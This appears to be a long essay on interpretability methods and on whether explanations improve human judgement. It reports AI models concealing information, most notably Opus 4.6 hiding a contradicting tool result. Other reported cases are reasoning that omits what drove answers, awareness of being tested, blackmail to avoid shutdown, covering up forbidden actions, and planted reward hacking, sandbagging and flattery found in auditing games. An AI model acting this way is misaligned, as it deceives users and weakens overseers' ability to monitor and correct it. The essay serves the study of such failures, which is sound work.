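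Even an accurate saliency map shows only which pixels mattered. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence for labeling a photo "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for labeling it "transverse flute". Neither map shows how the network used the dog's face to choose between the two labels. Rudin objects to showing maps only for the correct label, since the maps for all the labels could be identical even if the network were always wrong. Anyone using a saliency map can at least ask for the map of the second most likely label.

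### Images made to excite a unit

Saliency maps start with a real image, but researchers can also start with a unit and look for images that activate it strongly. They feed the network random noise, calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, adjust the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat this many times. The resulting image, called a feature visualisation, might contain feathers or fur. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how researchers extended the method from single units to combinations of units, because units don't work in isolation, and then to whole sets of activations that a real input produces.

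In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes images made to show what a unit represents in the same way as real photos. They made such images for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". In every layer, they measured how similar the activations for an artificial cat were to those for real cats. A score of 1 meant as similar as two real photos of the same class, and 0 meant no more similar than photos of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

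Some difference in early layers is harmless, because those layers respond to simple textures. But the mismatch continued in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects, which are the layers such images should help to explain. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its accuracy.

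Their mathematical argument is more general. A feature visualisation approximates the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and a second one can approximate the input at which it is lowest. People can't tell much from these two extremes about how the unit responds to other inputs. For example, between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at x = 0.8 the second is only about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, people who know only the two extremes can't be sure of predicting even whether a new input will bring the unit closer to its highest or its lowest activation. Being sure requires strong extra knowledge, such as a tight limit on how fast the activation can change. The images may still often be informative in practice, but people need other evidence to know when they are.

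### Checking and repairing the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods, such as finding real images that activate the same unit. They also want developers of new visualisation methods to compare the activations for artificial and real images, though passing that test wouldn't prove a method reliable. For maps of activations, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that shows where a t-SNE or UMAP plot has distorted distances. The problems it lists include false paths between groups and exaggerated differences between clusters.

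Such a display serves as a warning about the picture, but readers can't tell from it whether the network uses what the picture shows. The experiments on brackets and on easy and hard questions suggest two further tests. An inspector can run the network with only the dimensions in the picture, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They can also shift the activations along one direction and see which outputs change.

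*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to update explanations of a language model when its inputs change. These explanations describe the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Lim, Kim and colleagues find that new kinds of text, such as financial filings, rotate the directions in which the activations are largest, so a list learned from earlier text no longer fits. Their method rotates the list to match the new directions, then adjusts it to reproduce the new activations. It needs about 2,000 unlabeled sets of activations from the new text and takes under three seconds for models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

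One test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and prompts that tend to produce false statements. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 features that the explanation ranked highest and measured how far the score of the model's prediction fell. A larger fall means the explanation had identified features the model relied on. With the adjustment, the measure rose from 0.74 to 0.96. The gain was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, where the measure rose from 0.789 to 0.794. In most of their comparisons, the method did as well as or better than retraining the list on 100 million words or word fragments.

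Rotation alone aligned the list exactly with the directions in which GPT-2's activations were largest, but the measure fell from 0.74 to 0.44. As in the bracket networks, matching the largest activations was not enough to capture what the model relied on. The second step more than reversed this drop, but the method still discards weaker directions at the start, and a feature's meaning can change when its direction does. The method also needs examples of the new text, so people have to notice that the inputs have changed before they can repair the explanation.

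## Inspecting language models through simplified copies and text

The long list of directions that Lim and colleagues adjusted came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's activations into parts that people can name. Investigators need such tools because language models are so large. To learn why Llama wrote a particular word, they have to find the few activations that mattered among many millions. Some researchers do this by building a simplified copy of the model. Others train a second language model to describe the activations in words.

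### Splitting activations into features

Single units once looked like a poor place to start inspecting a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls a famous unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the units of a small language model rated for interpretability. The median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no idea of what it did. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units would have to store the concepts as overlapping directions, so each unit would take part in several unrelated concepts.

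Suppose two units have to store three features, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit goes up with the first feature and down with the other two, so its value alone doesn't reveal which features are present. The activations (2, 0) could be 2d₁. They could also be 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, because the three directions cancel out when added together. A sparse autoencoder settles such cases by preferring the description that uses less. It learns a list of directions dᵢ and gives each a strength fᵢ of zero or more, so as to minimise

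‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where a is the list of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a charge for every bit of strength used. In the example, the first description has a total strength of 2 and the second of 5, so the first wins.

There are far more directions, or features, than activations, but only a few features are active on any one text. A researcher can therefore collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, see what they have in common and name the feature. If hundreds of features were active on every text, the texts would have too much in common for this to work.

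The penalty that makes the features readable also causes some of the error. With λ at 0.2, the best strength for the first feature is 1.9 instead of 2, because the last 0.1 would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. A feature whose true strength is under 0.1 disappears. Later designs avoid this shrinking by allowing a fixed number of active features. They still drop the weakest features, though, and the network may depend on a weak signal, as the bracket networks did.

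A readable feature may also have nothing to do with what the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responses" to emotion, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests it ran. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps.

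Practical results have also been mixed. In a progress update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave them a lower priority.

Cammarata now thinks that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can study the units themselves. Almost none of the last layer's units in one image classifier had been interpretable. When he retrained it on the same data with a better architecture, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main job when positive and negative activations count separately, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as a single job. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of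 Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies that build models with unpublished architectures can tell whether such findings hold for those models.

If Cammarata is right, investigators could do without sparse autoencoders and so avoid their residual. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single units as detectors of harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Knowing what each unit responds to is only a start, because the model's output depends on how a great many units combine.

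### Tracing one answer through a simplified copy

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the calculation. It takes the input to a block of units and learns to reproduce the block's output, again using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can replace the original blocks with transcoders to get a copy of the model with named working parts.

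In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such a copy to trace how a language model arrives at one particular word. Their paper *Circuit Tracing* describes roughly this procedure:

1. Train transcoders whose features read from one layer and can contribute to all later ones, and substitute them for the original blocks. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt in question. Copy its attention weights into the replacement, and at every layer and position add an error term equal to whatever the transcoders got wrong.
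3. Calculate how much each active feature, input word and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Draw them as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows, and prune everything that has little influence on the output.
5. Strengthen or suppress some of the features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

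The error terms make up the difference between the copy and the original, so the two agree exactly on this one prompt, but they don't explain anything. Suppose the score for a word is 4, and the named features contribute 2.5, 0.8 and −0.5, for a total of 2.8. An error term has to supply the remaining 1.2. An investigator would then know that 30% of the score came from something the transcoders missed, but not what it was. This is still more informative than a surrogate tree, which doesn't show where it has gone wrong.

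In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have led to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two steps explain only part of how the model reached its answer.

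A later case applies the method to an actual fault. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a tool for running code that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) traces this answer with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem. When it answered, it attended to both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the early result, so "ends in 91" outweighed "ends in 92". A person can follow this account without knowing anything else about the model, as those who argue for inspection say is possible.

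Without error terms, the replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same next word as the original in about half of cases. Wu and colleagues' trees reached much higher agreement, but they imitated simpler predictions, whereas a language model selects from tens of thousands of word fragments. The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and its worked examples come from those successes. The researchers decided what counted as satisfying, so the figure is weak evidence of how well an outsider would do.

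Because the attention weights were copied, the 2025 graphs also couldn't show why the model attended to certain words. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of this work, one commenter worried about the error terms and simplifying assumptions but thought that more computing power and research might reduce them. The commenter also doubted that people could hold in mind all the relevant parts of even one pass through a model, and suggested that AI systems could do so for them.

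### Asking a second model about the activations

Activation oracles take up that suggestion. An oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations together with a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make each oracle from a copy of the model it will examine. They put placeholders in the question, one for each list of activations, and add the activations v to the oracle's own activations h at those places:

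h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different sources have a similar strength. The oracle then learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions the examined model received, such as what tone it was told to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions, for instance whether a film review is positive. In the largest set, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activations. This task needs no labels and can use any text.

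Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Twenty models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On another task, models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. On two of three such tasks, methods that don't use the model's internals did about as well as the oracle or worse. The best of these methods had the model complete a sentence like "The secret is".

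In a different test, the researchers taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for the facts. The oracle got about 14% right for openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered over 80% of direct open-ended questions correctly. The oracle's lower accuracy is not a serious problem when a model answers truthfully, because people can ask the model directly, but it shows how much an oracle may miss.

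These scores also indicate how often oracles make things up. An oracle has not learned to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low. On the secret-word task, 79% of its answers were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a refusal to help someone bypass an electronic lock, the oracle invented a story about choosing a memorable brand name.

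*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes how researchers have reduced such inventions by taking several answers to each question and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove random guesses, but not an error that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether the activations contain a concept and whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Investigators therefore can't rule out deception just because an oracle doesn't mention it.

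### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know, but nobody has such answers for most of what goes on inside a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by training a pair of language models, which they call a natural language autoencoder. The first model receives one list of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 word fragments. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and teaches the second to reconstruct more accurately.

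The score is R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Two untrained copies of the examined model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

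The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording, but the score fell only slightly. During training, the descriptions also became better at revealing things the researchers knew to be in the text, although the descriptions' writing got worse.

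The descriptions still contain false statements "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers could tell because some claims are about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than names and quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring positions rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a single claim was true.

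No such check exists for a statement that the model suspects or plans something. The best evidence for such a statement comes from changing the description and seeing what the model does. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time. Replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones had no such effect on Opus 4.6. A description that scores 0.6 to 0.8 can evidently still lack information the model needs at that point.

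For the answer of 491, both the descriptions and the attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out the result in advance. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy then and had not planned to deceive. The timing is reasonable evidence for that reading, but the claim about deception rests on the descriptions alone, because the graph confirms only the arithmetic.

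### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than using any of these methods. The reasoning is useful to an investigator only if it contains the considerations that led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

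These questions were easy enough that a model could use the hint without writing about it. On harder tasks, a model may need to write out its reasoning. In a 2025 paper (listed among Google DeepMind's work in *Shallow review of technical AI safety*), Emmons and colleagues argued that models struggle to evade monitoring when they need written reasoning to do the task.

That protection weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

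A model may behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use if it recognizes the situation as a test. To check whether a model treats a situation as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared its written reasoning with their descriptions of its activations. They took transcripts of Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations, described the activations at 50 random positions in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten evaluations. In seven of those, the model never wrote that it might be undergoing a test.

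Flagging a transcript because of a single description makes false alarms likely. If only one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work and flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. When they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same. The method can thus compare evaluations, but it can't measure how strongly a model suspects a test.

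In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, its written reasoning was more informative than the descriptions. The model wrote that the scenario might be a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The 50 positions usually fell outside the few sentences where it wrote this, and even descriptions from positions right next to those sentences gave no sign of it. Replacing the written reasoning with descriptions would have lost information, so it is better to use both.

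In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

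### From complete accounts to useful ones

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that researchers had to understand how AI systems work internally before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also gave the commercial reason that companies don't use AI for some high-stakes decisions because they can't set limits on the errors it might make.

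By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would work directly on problems that need solving before AI reaches general human-level ability, choose those that suit their skills, and measure progress by experiment. One of their examples was a study in which Lindsey's team altered the activations that represent being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the model less aware of evaluation. The researchers had to find one relevant direction and check its effect, but they didn't need to map the rest of the network.

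Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Demand for quick answers has also grown, because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

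These changes support part of the argument for inspection. Two teams that set out to understand whole networks now spend more of their time on particular questions, and they have answered some of them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions contained references to Russian long before the reply began, so researchers suspected that the model had learned from badly translated examples. They searched the training data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with replies still in the original language. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would have lost some time, but they would have found the error when they checked the data.

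The case for full understanding is stronger when someone wants to know that a model *lacks* a dangerous tendency. Finding one bad feature can establish that a problem exists, but finding none doesn't rule out a problem in the error terms, the blind spots or the positions nobody examined. A complete account would close these gaps, and Cammarata's results give some reason to think it is closer than the two teams suppose. Without one, investigators can only look in more places, which soon produces more text than a person can read. If each description is 500 word fragments long, describing every position in a 10,000-fragment transcript at a single layer would produce five million fragments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest having AI agents search and summarise the descriptions, but the investigator would then be reading one model's summary of a second model's account of a third.

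## Whether inspection improves human judgement

A chart of the factors behind a model's refusal makes the model safer only if someone judges better after seeing it. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, but they have measured different outcomes, and one can improve without the others. A parole officer who has studied a model's weights may only become more confident, or she may be able to predict its next score and still not notice when a score is wrong. Even if she notices, her decision won't improve unless she knows the right answer.

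### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all of these outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences between these four groups came almost entirely from the presentation.

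People who saw the two-fact model's weights were much better than the other groups at predicting its output, by about 0.9 standard deviations judging from the published test statistics. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Yet they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where people would on average have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

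The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers used this apartment as a test case. People who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected the price less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, the gap was about 0.3.

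Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from how unusual the apartment was, based on two further experiments. In the first, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. In the second, with 800 people, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but among those who were warned, the difference was not significant. The model in the second experiment had only two weights and a constant, fewer items than Cowan's estimate of working memory, so keeping a model small does not prevent this kind of distraction.

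### Data scientists and their charts

Experts might do better, since they know what the charts are for. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Six had an additive model, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to the average, 38, as can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

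Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything wrong with age. One of the others commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

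Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were rightly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less effort. This favours interpretable models, but reading the charts better did not make people significantly more reluctant to deploy the model.

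### Whether people and models do better together

An explanation can raise people's accuracy and still leave them less accurate than the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists several studies with this result. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with an AI system that gave explanations, but the system alone reached 87%. With such results, it would be sensible to let the system decide alone.

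Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Participants decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its level of confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was words or phrases highlighted by LIME or one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

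On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People helped by the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw only its confidence score, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. In all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either unaided people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score never improved accuracy significantly. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong answers is called over-reliance. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations of the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes on books were easy to spot, and participants may have learned to ignore it.

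A persuasive explanation can look harmless in an average. Its overall effect on accuracy is

(share of cases the model gets right) × (gain in those cases) − (share it gets wrong) × (loss in those cases)

Explanations that only persuade people to agree with a model do the most harm when the model is least accurate. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by one percentage point when the model is right and lowers it by four when the model is wrong. If the model is right 84% of the time, the net effect is a gain of 0.2 points, which is too small for most experiments to detect. If a distribution shift lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, the same explanation lowers people's accuracy by one point overall.

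Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations improved their accuracy. For beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it came with phrases that a researcher had highlighted, including a counter-argument if the AI's confidence was low. Only 57% found it useful with the confidence score alone, but adding the highlighted phrases did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Clinicians with a biased model

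In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each assessed two patients unaided, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also got explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes these as heatmaps over the chest X-rays, showing the areas behind the model's diagnosis.

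Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' judgement far more than the standard model helped it. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no model. Jabbour commented in Medical Xpress (2023) that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. These heatmaps, like other saliency maps, showed which areas mattered but not why.

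Elsewhere in medicine, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* similarly found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. However, a doctor who agrees with a wrong model may have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by also running the AI in the background, hidden from some of the doctors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, it matched 57% of first diagnoses by doctors who could see it and 40% by doctors who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

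Explanations add little to human accuracy when a model's predictions are already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### Combining the studies

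Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, agree that the average benefit is small at best. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People with explained AI did better than people with no help. But in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, explained AI helped only slightly more than AI without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

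Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, set a harder test by comparing people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and checked whether participants got feedback, meaning they were told the right answer after each case. Hedges' g is the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. With explanations but no feedback, people with AI help did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

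Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random. Bansal and colleagues' participants got feedback after every answer and outperformed the AI, as this account predicts, but explanations helped them no more than the confidence score alone. Feedback is also hardest to get where it would matter most. If a board refuses parole, for example, nobody finds out whether the prisoner would have reoffended.

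In some experiments, however, explanations did improve people's judgement. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two in which experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first seen an explanation of how the AI generally worked judged their own ability better and delegated more often and more effectively. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

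### Searching for planted faults

The participants in most of these experiments had to judge one case after another. Investigators who are looking for a fault can take longer, choose their own test cases and follow up anything odd. Some of the best evidence on how well they do comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a language model to have a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it.

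In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process in ways its developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. In a different test in 2025, access to models' outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

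Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as needed. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

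With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which doesn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that look inside the model were less useful overall, and their effect depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average among models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points among models with the stronger training.

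Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. With each of two external tools, it succeeded in 15.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and never gave the model the right kind of problem. Tools could also mislead the agent. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

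A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma misread a line of code that picks a random number. It said that randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The misleading names had evidently caused the error.

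The researchers collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, but could not run the edited prompt. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, whichever of three AI families made the predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Rerunning the model with an edited prompt revealed the causes directly and cost one or two dollars per investigation.

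Both studies used AI agents as inspectors, so the same tools might help people more or less than they helped the agents. But the agents' failures resemble those of Kaur's data scientists, who also had the evidence available to them.

### Why the record is mixed

Inexperience explains only part of this. The apartment and review experiments used members of the public, but data scientists also misread the kind of chart made for them, and heatmaps gave neurosurgeons and hospital clinicians little or no help. Clinicians can know medicine without knowing what a heatmap means. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the scrambled charts, so practice with the tools probably helps.

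The time people spend on inspection also matters. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, which leaves little time to question the AI. The healthcare review reports that people sometimes relied too much on the AI when time was short or an explanation was very reassuring. Lage and colleagues' participants took longer over complex rules but made no more mistakes. Extra time should therefore help when an explanation contains the answer, but it can't make up for information the explanation lacks.

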